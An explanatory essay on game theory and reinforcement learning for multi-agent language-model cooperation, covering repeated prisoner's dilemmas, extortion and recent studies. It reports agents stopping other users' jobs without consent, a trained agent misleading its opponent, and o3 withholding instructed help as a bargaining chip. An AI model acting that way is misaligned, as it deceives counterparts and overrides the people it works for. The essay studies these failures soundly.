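# Training language models to cooperate without becoming exploitable

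## Cooperation, exploitation and reciprocity in repeated games

Language models increasingly work as agents that book appointments, run computing jobs and bargain over prices for a person or a firm, and they meet agents that work for somebody else. When their users' interests partly conflict, training can fail in two ways. An agent that helps everyone loses out to any selfish agent, while one trained only on its own user's reward tends to destroy cooperation that would have benefited both sides. The methods for avoiding both failures draw on the theory of repeated games and on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error.

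*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) simulated a research cluster with a shared computing budget, where each researcher gives a list of overnight jobs to a separate agent. In one scenario, four researchers want 288 million tokens of work (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write) from a budget of 100 million. Suppose that only two of them, Nadia and Viktor, share the budget, and that it covers the jobs that matter most to each. If both agents submit only those jobs, both users are satisfied. If Viktor's agent submits everything while Nadia's holds back, Viktor gets nearly all of his work done and Nadia gets little. If both submit everything, the budget runs out and both are left with half-finished jobs.

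Across 25 scenarios of this kind, teams of agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, with one agent per user, reached 30% of the best achievable value, compared with 64% for a single agent serving everybody. Little of that gap looks like calculated selfishness. In the larger teams many agents never acted, and teams used tokens on work that nobody finished. Agents built on GPT and Qwen models did stop or shrink other users' jobs without consent, roughly four to seven times per run, but the group usually scored higher in runs where this happened. The experiment is therefore mostly evidence of bad coordination. A simpler game, with two players and two moves each, helps isolate the incentive to be selfish.

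### One round

A social dilemma is a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly, yet all do worse if all act selfishly. The standard two-player case is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles with this structure at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story about two prisoners, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma*. In the budget example, to cooperate is to hold back the unimportant jobs, and to defect is to submit everything. Give the outcomes these payoffs, Nadia's first:

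| | Viktor's agent cooperates | Viktor's agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Nadia's agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Nadia's agent defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is the strategy that scores most against a fixed opponent strategy. If Viktor's agent cooperates, the best response is to defect, which scores 4 points instead of 3. If Viktor's agent defects, the best response is still to defect, which scores 1 instead of 0. Defection therefore strictly dominates cooperation, meaning that it scores more whatever the other side does. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others', so nobody gains by changing alone. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium here, and it yields 2 points in total, compared with 6 for mutual cooperation.

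Current language models play the single round as this analysis predicts. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models on four one-shot social dilemmas, including a prisoner's dilemma, and all six defected throughout, with or without step-by-step reasoning. Defecting is rational by the standards of game theory, because a player who cares only about its own payoff and will never meet the other player again has no reason to cooperate.

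### Why another round matters

If the two agents meet every night, each can respond to what the other did the night before, so acting selfishly can leave an agent worse off later.

Repetition supports cooperation only if the players don't know which round will be the last. Suppose both agents know that round 20 is the last. Nothing follows it, so both defect. Then nothing they do in round 19 can affect round 20, so both defect in round 19 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This argument, called backward induction, depends heavily on each player being certain that the other is rational, and certain of the other's certainty. People in long games of fixed length don't follow it. They behave much as they would in open-ended games until the last few rounds, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Theorists usually avoid the problem by making the length random,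 so that after every round the game continues with probability δ and otherwise stops.

How large must δ be for cooperation to hold? Take a partner who cooperates until the first defection and then never again, a strategy that goes by the name of grim trigger. Defecting against this partner gains 1 point now (4 instead of 3) and costs 2 points in every later round (1 instead of 3). The expected number of later rounds is δ + δ² + δ³ + …, which sums to δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation pays at least as well as defection when the expected loss covers the gain:

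$$\frac{2\delta}{1-\delta} \ge 1 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \delta \ge \frac{4-3}{4-1} = \frac{1}{3}$$

In general, the fraction's numerator is the temptation, the extra payoff from defecting on a cooperator. Its denominator is the difference between the payoff for that defection and the payoff for the mutual defection that follows. Many of the classic studies pay 5 rather than 4 for defecting on a cooperator, which makes the fraction 1/2.

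A continuation probability of 1/3 is a low threshold, since a game that continues with that probability after each round lasts only one and a half rounds on average. Agents that deal with each other week after week easily exceed it, provided each can recognise the other and see what it did last time.

But the condition only makes cooperation possible; it doesn't guarantee it. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, at every value of δ, because neither gains by cooperating alone. There are many other equilibria between these extremes, with any share of mutual cooperation from none to all, a result called the folk theorem. Which equilibrium a pair of learning agents reaches depends on where they start and how they learn, so we can't predict it from theory alone.

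### Twenty rounds, four pairings

Grim trigger is a harsh strategy, since one slip ends cooperation for good. A milder one is tit-for-tat: cooperate in the first round, then copy whatever the other player did in the round before. With the payoffs above, the 1/3 condition happens to hold for tit-for-tat as well. (Defecting once against it and then making up gains 1 point and costs 3 in the next round, which is a bad trade as soon as δ passes 1/3.)

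Here is how tit-for-tat compares with two simpler strategies over 20 rounds, when the players don't know in advance that 20 is the number:

| First player | Second player | First player's total | Second player's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | Constant defector | 0 | 80 |
| Tit-for-tat | Constant defector | 19 | 23 |
| Tit-for-tat | Tit-for-tat | 60 | 60 |
| Constant defector | Constant defector | 20 | 20 |

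The first pairing shows the simplest form of exploitation, in which one agent gains at another's expense because the other keeps cooperating. Tit-for-tat loses the first round to the defector, 0 to 4, and then scores 1 point in each of the other 19. It would have scored 20 by defecting from the start, so its exploitability, the amount an opponent can make it lose, is 1 point against this opponent. It loses that point because it cooperates in the first round, before it has seen how the opponent plays. Cooperating first also lets it score 60 with another tit-for-tat player, three times what a defector scores against another defector.

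The second player's column matters just as much, because it shows whether a selfish player would cooperate. Against the unconditional cooperator, a selfish player makes 80 by defecting and 60 by cooperating, so it defects. Against tit-for-tat, it makes 23 by defecting and 60 by cooperating, so it cooperates.

Conditional cooperation, or reciprocity, works better than cooperating at a fixed rate. It means cooperating with those who cooperate and withdrawing cooperation from those who do not. An agent that cooperates on a coin flip makes about 10 points against the constant defector, fewer than tit-for-tat makes, and about 40 with tit-for-tat as a partner, when it could have made 60. Changing that rate doesn't help. As long as the agent's rate of cooperation ignores what the partner does, the partner's best response is to defect every time, because nothing the partner does will change what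 the agent does next.

By the same arithmetic, an unconditional cooperator and tit-for-tat score 60 each, as do two unconditional cooperators. The exploitable agent and the robust one behave identically with cooperative partners, and their behavior differs only when a partner defects.

### Axelrod's tournaments

Tit-for-tat became famous through two tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran in the early 1980s, in which people submitted computer programs to play the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Every program played every other, a copy of itself, and a program that moved at random, and the highest average score won. Tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won the first tournament against 13 other entries. Axelrod then published the results and ran a second tournament with 63 strategies, which tit-for-tat also won. This time he hid the length of the matches so that nobody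 could plan a defection for the last round.

Axelrod attributed tit-for-tat's success to never defecting first, retaliating at once, and forgiving as soon as the other side returns to cooperation. He also credited it with being easy to understand and not being envious. Tit-for-tat cannot outscore its opponent in a match, and in the table above it lost to the defector by 4 points. It won tournaments by scoring well with many partners, while more aggressive programs won their matches but lowered each other's scores.

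Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the tournament's surviving code running again and reran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the reruns. A program by Otto Borufsen won most of the rest. It plays much like tit-for-tat, but checks every 25 turns whether the opponent seems to be playing randomly or mostly defecting, and if so stops cooperating. Tit-for-tat's original win was therefore not a fluke, though Borufsen's program might have won with different luck.

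However, the opponents in the second tournament suited tit-for-tat. Entrants had read about the first tournament, many wrote programs to cooperate with tit-for-tat, and the average program cooperated 75% of the time. When Knight and colleagues expanded the tournament to 272 strategies, the best of the original entries, Borufsen's, came 16th. Researchers had produced most of the top strategies by automated search, and these seem to have succeeded partly by exploiting weaker opponents. Tit-for-tat also ranks lower when random errors occasionally change a move, because it retaliates against accidental defections as if they were deliberate.

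The prisoner's dilemma tournaments are good evidence that reciprocity does well among players who can respond to it. They are poor evidence that tit-for-tat is the best strategy in general, because no strategy is best against every opponent. For example, it is best to always defect against a player that ignores the history, but to always cooperate with one that punishes a single defection forever. Since the best strategy depends on whom an agent will meet, choosing training partners is a large part of designing an agent that learns.

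### Extortion

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found a subtler kind of exploiter than the player who simply defects, which had been the main worry for thirty years after Axelrod. They studied strategies that remember only the previous round, each fully described by four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of that round. They proved that, for some choices of these probabilities, a player can force a fixed linear relation between the two players' long-run average scores, whatever strategy the opponent uses and however many rounds the opponent remembers.

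Tit-for-tat is one of these strategies, and it enforces equal payoffs. Extortionate strategies enforce an unequal split, in which the extortioner takes the larger share of the gains but the other player still does best by cooperating. With an extortion factor of 3, for example, the extortioner gains three times as much over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 as the victim does.

Press and Dyson's formulas, applied to payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, give this strategy among others:

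- after mutual cooperation, cooperate with probability 80%
- after cooperating while the other defected, 50%
- after defecting while the other cooperated, 30%
- after mutual defection, never

If the victim always cooperates, the extortioner settles into cooperating in 60% of rounds and defecting in the rest. The extortioner then averages 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.4 points a round, while the victim averages 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, well below the 3 each would get if both always cooperated. But if the victim always defects, both averages drift to 1. Since the two scores rise and fall together, 1.8 is the best the victim can do against this strategy.

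The opponent most at risk is a naive learner, an agent that improves its own reward and treats other agents as a fixed part of the environment. Every small step that raises its own score takes it closer to full cooperation and raises the extortioner's score three times as fast. Press and Dyson simulated ten versions of such a learner against an extortioner with a factor of 5, and all ten ended up giving the extortioner the maximum score. They did not prove that this always happens.

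A player who suspects that the extortioner might change its strategy can refuse to cooperate, accept a lower score, and hope for better terms. Tit-for-tat resists automatically. It enforces equal scores while the extortioner enforces unequal gains, and both conditions can hold only if neither player gains anything, so they end in mutual defection at 1 point each. Tit-for-tat is therefore safe from extortion, but it gives up the extra points it could have earned by cooperating, and it gets nothing in return if the extortioner has, in Press and Dyson's phrase, "gone to lunch" and left a fixed strategy running.

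Extortion does badly among many players, for much the same reason. Two extortioners who meet also end up with 1 point each. In a 19-strategy tournament described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an extortionate strategy won the second-largest number of individual matches but had the second-lowest total score. Extortion does well in a long relationship between two fixed parties. The experiments in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* paired people with computer players, and more than half of the extortionate computer players scored above the mutual-cooperation payoff. Extortionate computer players outscored generous ones when the games were long enough and the people knew they were facing a machine.

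The choice of opponent matters when testing a trained agent, because an agent that can resist a constant defector can still be exploited by an extortioner. An extortioner cooperates more than half the time, so its average cooperation rate makes it look fairly friendly.

### How a language model learns a strategy

Unlike the strategies that Axelrod's entrants wrote by hand, a language model's strategy comes from training, which is described in the terms of reinforcement learning.

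The model's policy gives the probability of each possible action in every situation. The situation is the text so far, including the rules of the game, the history of play and any messages from the other side. The action is the text the model writes next, which a program converts into a move. The reward is a number, here the model's payoff for the round. During training, the model plays many games, and its policy shifts towards actions that led to higher rewards.

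"More" needs a point of comparison, and that is the advantage: how much better an action turned out than the agent's average from the same situation. Take a single round against a partner who cooperates half the time. Cooperating earns 1.5 on average and defecting 2.5. If the agent itself currently does each half the time, its average is 2, so defection has an advantage of +0.5 and cooperation of −0.5. A policy-gradient method turns such numbers into changes in the model's parameters, θ:

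$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t A_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

The last factor is the direction in which to move the parameters to make the policy π more likely to take action *a* in situation *s*. The size of the advantage *A* sets how far to move, and a negative advantage reverses the direction. J is the total expected reward. The discount γ makes later rounds count for less and has the same mathematical role as the continuation probability δ. The oldest method of this family is REINFORCE.

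In a single round, defection earns exactly 1 point more than cooperation, however often the partner cooperates, so every update pushes the model toward defection. In a repeated game, the advantage of a move also depends on later rounds, so cooperation can earn more. But training will favor cooperation only if the partners in the sampled games answer cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection.

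Estimating the average is the hard part in practice. One approach trains a second network to predict it, which has often proved unstable for language models. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) needs no second network, because it samples several answers to the same prompt and uses their mean reward as the baseline. If four answers earn 60, 60, 40 and 20, the mean is 45 and their advantages are +15, +15, −5 and −25. This is harder in games with many turns, because each turn has a different history and sampling a new group at every turn would take too much computation. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, instead start several complete games from the same random seed, so that they share the same chance events, and compare each game's return with the average of the others.

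Researchers rarely adjust all of a model's billions of parameters in such experiments. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original model frozen and trains a small adapter beside it. For each large weight matrix, the adapter has two thin matrices whose product is added to the original weights. A 4,000 by 4,000 matrix has 16 million entries, while its adapter at rank 32, the size that Piche and colleagues used, has only 256,000. One copy of the original model can then serve many agents, each with its own adapter.

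In self-play, an agent trains against copies of itself. This requires no outside opponents, but an agent that meets only its latest copy can forget how to play against other opponents. Piche and colleagues therefore stored earlier adapters and drew the opponent from them in about half of the games. Another problem is that the policy gradient formula treats the other player as a fixed part of the environment, while in self-play the other player changes with every update.

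## What ordinary training does to a model's willingness to cooperate

Two kinds of training count as ordinary here. One is reinforcement learning on the agent's own reward in games with other agents, which a firm would naturally use to improve its negotiating agent. The other is the general post-training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, which usually doesn't involve games. Both seem to lower cooperation, though the evidence on the first is much cleaner.

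### Why a naive learner defects

Defecting always earns a player 1 point more than cooperating in the current round, as the previous section showed, while a partner who cooperates instead of defecting adds 3 points to the player's score. So cooperating raises the player's total score only if it makes the partner sufficiently more likely to cooperate later.

Call that effect r: the partner's probability of cooperating after the agent cooperated, minus its probability after the agent defected. If the partner looks back only one round, cooperating costs 1 point now and brings 3r points in the next round, which the learner discounts by γ. Cooperation has the higher advantage only if

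$$3\gamma r > 1 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad r > \frac{1}{3\gamma}$$

With γ = 0.9, r has to exceed 0.37. Tit-for-tat has an r of 1, well above that threshold. A friendly partner that cooperates 90% of the time after cooperation and 70% of the time after defection has an r of 0.2. Giving up 1 point to cooperate with this partner returns only 0.54, so a naive learner that trains against it will learn to defect.

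Self-play adds a further problem. The condition is the same whether the partner has just cooperated or just defected, so an update pushes the model toward cooperating in both cases or toward defecting in both. Nothing teaches it to cooperate with cooperators and punish defectors. Even if two copies start out reciprocal enough for cooperation to pay, training also makes them more forgiving of defection. That shrinks r, and once r drops below 0.37 the updates reverse. (This can take a long time if the copies seldom defect, because then they get little practice at forgiving.)

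### Three games, one outcome

Researchers have known since the 1990s that small neural networks trained on their own reward end up always defecting. A chat model might behave differently because it has already absorbed social norms from human text. Piche and colleagues tested this with three two-player games, each lasting ten rounds.

The simplest is an iterated prisoner's dilemma. The prompt never names the game and calls the moves A and B, since the models have probably read about it. The payoff for defecting on a cooperator is 5 rather than 4.

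In Split No-Comm, the players divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each type of item is worth 1 or 10 to each player, both can see all the values, and they always disagree about the value of at least one type. Both players state at the same time how much of each type they want. If the claims fit within the supply, each gets what it asked for, and otherwise the items are divided in proportion to the claims. With q items available and claims of p₁ and p₂, player 1 receives

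$$q_1 = \frac{q\,p_1}{\max(q,\; p_1 + p_2)}$$

Trust-and-Split uses the same rule for ten coins but hides the values. Each player gets a secret hand of rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the player with the losing hand. The players send one message each, claim coins simultaneously, and then see each other's hands and claims before the next round.

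If both players are honest and leave all the coins to the winning hand, they average 50 points a round each. If both always claim all ten coins, each gets five coins and averages 27.5 points. If a greedy player faces an honest and generous one, the greedy player averages 52.5 and the other 25. So Trust-and-Split is a prisoner's dilemma, but greed gains a player only 2.5 points a round while the partner loses 25. By the same reasoning as above, cooperation would be the better choice with an r of just over 0.1, so it ought to be much easier to sustain here.

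Piche and colleagues used self-play to train Qwen, Llama and Gemma models of 4 to 8 billion parameters to maximize their own reward, and all of them ended at the greedy payoffs in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model began above that level and drifted down to it. In the two splitting games, the Qwen models briefly did better before falling to the greedy payoffs, while the Llama and Gemma models started low and went straight to them. In Split No-Comm, the models learned to claim the maximum amount of every item, including items that the other player valued ten times as much.

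In Trust-and-Split the trained agents told each other their hands honestly and then claimed every coin. Honesty costs nothing in that situation, since the coins get split evenly whoever holds the better hand. (Trained against a fixed and more trusting opponent, GPT-OSS-120B, an agent learned to mislead it as well.)

Neither the game's known length nor the choice of opponents explains this result. Piche and colleagues saw no difference when they trained with games of random length instead of ten rounds, where agents could have used backward induction. When they added stored earlier versions of the agents as opponents, instead of using only the latest copies, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct still earned exactly 1 point a round in the prisoner's dilemma, the payoff for constant mutual defection.

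Before that training, the model cooperated in all 100 rounds it played in Gao and Raffo's *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), which showed it the running payoffs and used colors for moves. The prompts differ, so this isn't a proper before-and-after comparison, but it suggests that a strong habit of cooperating gives little protection against training on the agent's own reward.

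### General post-training and the memory curse

Most deployed models have never trained on games like these. The effect of ordinary training on their willingness to cooperate is harder to establish, and the best evidence concerns how they handle a long shared history.

Reciprocity requires some memory, but tit-for-tat needs only the previous round. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of seven open models play four social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds and varied how many past rounds the models could see. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the visible history grew. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92% of prisoner's dilemma rounds with the last two rounds visible and in 21% with the last 80 visible. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 95% or more.

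Retaliation is the likely cause. One stray defection provokes another, and in a long prompt both remain visible for dozens of rounds, encouraging more defections. To test whether prompt length was the cause, Liu and colleagues kept the length fixed but replaced the real history with an invented one in which everyone had cooperated, and cooperation largely returned. In many cases, cooperation also declined less when the models answered without writing out their reasoning.

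They also trained a LoRA adapter for Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about future rounds. With 80 visible rounds, this raised cooperation by 15 to 79 percentage points, depending on the game. However, 98% of the training examples ended in a decision to cooperate, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate. A model that almost always cooperates with a copy of itself could well cooperate no matter what the other player does.

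Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *COOPSHIFT*, looked for the stage of training at which the memory curse sets in. They took seven families of open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and compared three checkpoints (saved versions) from each: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and the model after further training on human preferences or rewards. Copies of each of the 21 checkpoints played seven social dilemmas for 200 rounds, seeing either the last 2 rounds or the last 40. In the six games with two possible moves, the longer history changed the cooperation rate as follows:

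| Checkpoint | Average change, percentage points | Families in which cooperation fell |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | −1.2 | 2 of 7 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | −8.1 | 7 of 7 |
| After preference or reward training | −10.9 | 7 of 7 |

Most of the decline in cooperation is already present after supervised fine-tuning. The further drop of about 3 points after reinforcement learning is small enough to be noise, so the decline should not be attributed to reinforcement learning in particular.

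The models' cooperation rates differ far more than the changes in those rates do. In a three-player version of the prisoner's dilemma with 40 visible rounds, base models cooperated about 54% of the time, fine-tuned models 14%, and preference- or reward-trained models 10%. But the base models' rate hardly moved when cooperation became less rewarding, and 54% is close to the rate expected from random choice, so the gap may not mean that post-training destroyed a natural willingness to cooperate. Base models didn't choose at random in every game, since in others they made the cooperative move up to 87% of the time. Still, post-training may be partly teaching models to respond to incentives at all.

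*COOPSHIFT* also reports results from a public goods game, where players contribute to a pool that is multiplied and shared out equally. In a single round, the preference- or reward-trained checkpoints contributed about 9 points more often than the fine-tuned ones, but this difference disappeared over 200 rounds. Someone who tested only one round would have picked the wrong checkpoint as the better cooperator, or at least measured a difference that doesn't last.

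### What self-play between copies cannot show

Nearly all of these results come from copies of one model playing each other. Such games show how well a group of identical agents does, but they show little about whether any agent responds to its partner's behavior. For example, an unconditional cooperator and tit-for-tat get the same score when each plays against a copy of itself, as the 20-round table showed.

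Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, built a game that separates the two. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, then with probability p everyone loses what they kept. If the players split the target equally, each contributes 20 units and keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each keeps an expected 40(1 − p), so a group that cares about its average payoff should contribute only if p is above one half.

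Groups of copies of the same model looked cooperative, with four of the five commercial models tested contributing roughly the equal share at every positive level of risk. But four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero, where a contribution helps nobody. When asked separately, three of the models could mostly identify which choice earned more at a given risk, yet they still contributed the same amount.

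When grouped with five scripted players who never paid anything, the models still paid between 8 and 31 of their 40 units on average, even though the target was out of reach. Trying to find out what the others would do might explain the early payments, but not the further 11 or 12 units that Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 paid after the target had become mathematically impossible. A group of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents never missed the target, but when Qwen3-235B replaced one of them, the group reached it in only 11 of 30 games, mostly because Qwen tends to pay nothing in the last round.

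So a high score in self-play is compatible with being exploitable, and also with failing as soon as one partner behaves a little differently.

### From nicer than people to free riding

*Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024), an early test of chat models, had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100-round prisoner's dilemmas against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people typically do, and readily forgave opponents that defected less than 30% of the time. Those opponents ignored the history, so always defecting would have scored the most, and forgiving them lost points. Llama 3 took advantage of its opponent unless the opponent always cooperated. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) had also found less forgiveness, in tests that included GPT-4 against a partner that defects once and then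 cooperates.

Small chat models don't seem to distinguish between fixed and changing partners the way people do. In the human data that Gao and Raffo used for comparison, people cooperated 56% of the time with a fixed partner and 29% when partners changed every round. Several of the models stayed above 80% even with changing partners.

Models trained to reason at length before answering have often behaved more selfishly. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran a public goods game with seven copies of a model over 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens a round, and the game multiplied contributions by 1.6 before sharing them out. In a group of seven, contributing a token benefited the group as a whole but returned only 0.23 tokens to the contributor. Agents could also join a group whose members could spend tokens to reward or punish each other.

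OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5 or fewer of its 20 tokens 69% of the time. The four conventional chat models never gave that little, and Llama 3.3 70B gave almost 19 tokens on average. But o3-mini, also a reasoning model, never gave that little either when set to medium effort. It kept giving around 11 tokens and hardly changed that amount in response to what the others did.

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested whether rational self-interest explains the failure to cooperate by removing the conflict of interest. Ten agents needed information that the others held, sharing it carried no penalty, and the prompt told everyone to maximize the group's total revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result and the weaker o3-mini 50%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79%. Across the eight models tested, general capability had almost no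 correlation with the result, but eight models are too few to rule out a moderate one.

Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time to test whether the agents were unwilling to cooperate or lacked the skill. When a program answered every request, o3 reached 95%, so it could do the work. When a program made the requests and o3 had to answer them, the group reached 15%. In its written reasoning, o3 described information as a bargaining chip. A bonus for sharing, worth a tenth of a task's value, nearly tripled its output.

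The automated requests may have distorted behavior somewhat, because o3-mini did much worse with them (17%) than without them. Even so, o3 disobeyed its instructions by withholding help it could have given at no loss to itself. Selfish calculation can't explain that, and a habit of treating any exchange as a negotiation seems more likely. Reasoning ability alone can't explain it either, since Gemini 2.5 Pro also reasons before it answers.

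### One agent for each user

The newest models seem to fail differently in realistic work. The budget-sharing experiment from the previous section was one of four environments in Paliskara and colleagues' study, which covered 77 scenarios. In the others, agents had to schedule urgent patients at a fully booked clinic, arrange group meals and trips, or get code changes merged before a deadline. In all four environments, a single agent serving all users generally did better than a team with one agent per user.

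Few of these losses required an agent to be selfish. In the group bookings, one user had a specific request, such as eating early because of medication. The user's agent nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the final order, but that agent had received it before ordering only 47–67% of the time. In the clinic, Claude Opus 5 agents often had all the facts about an urgent patient but still booked a later day to avoid moving a routine appointment.

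Simple changes fixed much of this. With Opus 5, adding three instructions, including one to offer urgent patients only same-day visits, raised the clinic team's success rate from 71% to 95%, above the single agent's 84%. For the group bookings, Paliskara and colleagues blocked checkout until the ordering agent had read its messages, then reran the episodes that had failed. With Opus 5, the agents honored the request in about 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% of reruns without the block. Such rules would not have helped in Trust-and-Split, where the agents exchanged honest information but still took all the coins.

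In about two-thirds to three-quarters of the group bookings, at least one agent made an edit that conflicted with the user's specific request, such as removing an item the user had asked for.

### Why the studies disagree

These studies describe models as too generous, selfish, rigid or merely disorganized. Differences in what the prompts asked for and who the partners were explain some of the disagreement.

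| Study | Goal stated in the prompt | Partners |
|---|---|---|
| Fontana and colleagues | Most points in the long run | Random players |
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | None | Copies |
| Yadav and colleagues | Highest revenue for the group | Copies |
| Huynh and colleagues | None, or own payoff only | Copies, scripts and other models |

How much a model contributes can depend heavily on the goal it is given. When Huynh and colleagues told the models that only their own payoff counted, Claude Haiku 4.5's contribution at zero risk fell from 21 units to almost nothing, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's fell from 20 to about 1. Removing moral language without stating a goal had hardly any effect. A model that isn't given a goal has to infer one, and models differ in what they infer. This may also be why the recent models in *CoopEval* always defected in a single round, while most of the models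 Huynh and colleagues tested kept contributing even when it brought no benefit.

The story around the game also affects how often models cooperate. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025) presented a prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game either neutrally or as a moral choice, such as whether to violate users' privacy to beat a competitor. GPT-4o cooperated 20% of the time in the neutral version and 68% in the moral one, while DeepSeek-R1 went from 1% to 15%. A model's cooperation rate in one wording is therefore a poor guide to its rate in another, though the ranking of models is somewhat more stable.

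The effect of model generation is the hardest to isolate. The move from Llama 2 to Llama 3 and the arrival of reasoning models both suggest a trend toward selfishness, but there are many exceptions. Qwen-3-235B never cooperated in Backmann and colleagues' neutral games, where it ran as a reasoning model. The version without reasoning paid 18 units for no benefit in Huynh and colleagues' zero-risk game. Among the newest models, Claude Opus 5 never interfered with other users' jobs in the shared-budget experiment, unlike the GPT and Qwen agents. Differences between developers are at least as large as any trend over time.

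## Adding concern for others to the reward

An agent trained only on its own payoff learns to defect because nothing in its reward penalizes defection. The most direct remedy is to add a prosocial reward term, which values others' payoffs, fairness or a moral rule. Economists and psychologists have long used such terms to model human behavior, so several formulas already exist. They differ mainly in how they treat a partner who defects, which determines whether the trained agent cooperates conditionally or is easily exploited.

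### A weight on the other side's payoff

The simplest formula adds the partner's payoff, multiplied by a weight w:

$$u_i = \pi_i + w\,\pi_j$$

With w = 0 the agent is selfish, and with w = 1 it maximizes the sum of the two payoffs. In the running prisoner's dilemma, the agent's rewards become:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3 + 3w | 4w |
| **Agent defects** | 4 | 1 + w |

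Against a cooperator, cooperating earns more if 3 + 3w > 4. Against a defector, it earns more if 4w > 1 + w. Both conditions simplify to w > 1/3, because cooperating lowers the agent's score by 1 point and raises the partner's by 3, whatever the partner does. So in a single round, no value of w produces a conditional cooperator. An agent with a weight below 1/3 defects against everybody, and an agent with a weight above 1/3 cooperates with everybody, including a constant defector that gets 4 points a round and leaves it with none.

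With other payoffs, the two thresholds differ, though not always in a useful direction. If the payoff for defecting on a cooperator is 5, the agent cooperates with defectors once w passes 1/4, but with cooperators only once w passes 2/3. At a weight of 1/2, it therefore defects on cooperators and cooperates with defectors. If that payoff is 3.5 instead, weights between 1/6 and 2/5 produce reciprocity. A general-purpose agent will meet many games, and one fixed weight would make it reciprocal in some and exploitable in others.

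A weight below 1/3 can still help when the game repeats. A naive learner with γ = 0.9 needs a partner whose reciprocity r (the extra probability of cooperating after the agent has cooperated) exceeds 0.37. With a weight on the partner's payoff, cooperating costs only 1 − 3w now, and the partner's cooperation next round is worth 3 − w, so the condition becomes

$$r > \frac{1-3w}{\gamma\,(3-w)}$$

With w = 0.2, the threshold drops to 0.16. The learner now cooperates with the friendly but rather indifferent partner, whose r is 0.2, and still defects against a constant defector, whose r is 0. But it acquires whichever habit suits the partners it trained with. Adding the weight doesn't train it to tell partners apart during a game.

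Piche and colleagues tested w = 1 in Trust-and-Split, the game in which honest players leave all the coins to whoever holds the winning hand. They rewarded two copies of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with the sum of both players' payoffs, and the trained agents each earned 49.9 points a round with one another, out of a maximum of 50. Against agents trained only on their own payoffs, they earned 17.5 while their opponents earned 50.6. An honest and generous player gets 25 against a greedy one, so these agents seem to have conceded coins even when the coins were worth more to them.

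The reward only partly explains why Piche and colleagues' cooperators can be exploited. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that maximizes the sum of both players' points gets a reward of 4 when its partner exploits it and 6 when both cooperate, so it has a reason to punish a partner who would respond by cooperating. Punishing lowers its reward by 2 in the current round and raises it by 2 in every later round in which the partner cooperates as a result. But these cooperators trained only with copies that shared their goal, so they never met a partner worth punishing.

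### Aversion to unequal outcomes

Economists had a related puzzle about people, who often free ride on others' contributions but will also pay to punish free riders. Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, showed that the puzzle goes away if some people dislike unequal outcomes. Their formula, inequity aversion, subtracts a penalty for being behind and another for being ahead:

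$$u_i = \pi_i - \alpha\max(\pi_j-\pi_i,\,0) - \beta\max(\pi_i-\pi_j,\,0)$$

The same prisoner's dilemma now looks like this:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3 | −4α |
| **Agent defects** | 4 − 4β | 1 |

If β exceeds 1/4, the agent is a conditional cooperator, even in a single round. It does better by cooperating with a cooperator and, for any α ≥ 0, by defecting against a defector.

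*Distribution*, a chapter of online notes on behavioral economics, makes the reason clearer by rearranging the formula into a weight on each agent's payoff. An agent that is ahead puts a weight of β on its partner's payoff and 1 − β on its own. At β = 1/4, it values its partner's payoff a third as much as its own, the same as at w = 1/3. An agent that is behind puts a weight of −α on its partner's payoff, so it wants to lower that payoff rather than raise it.

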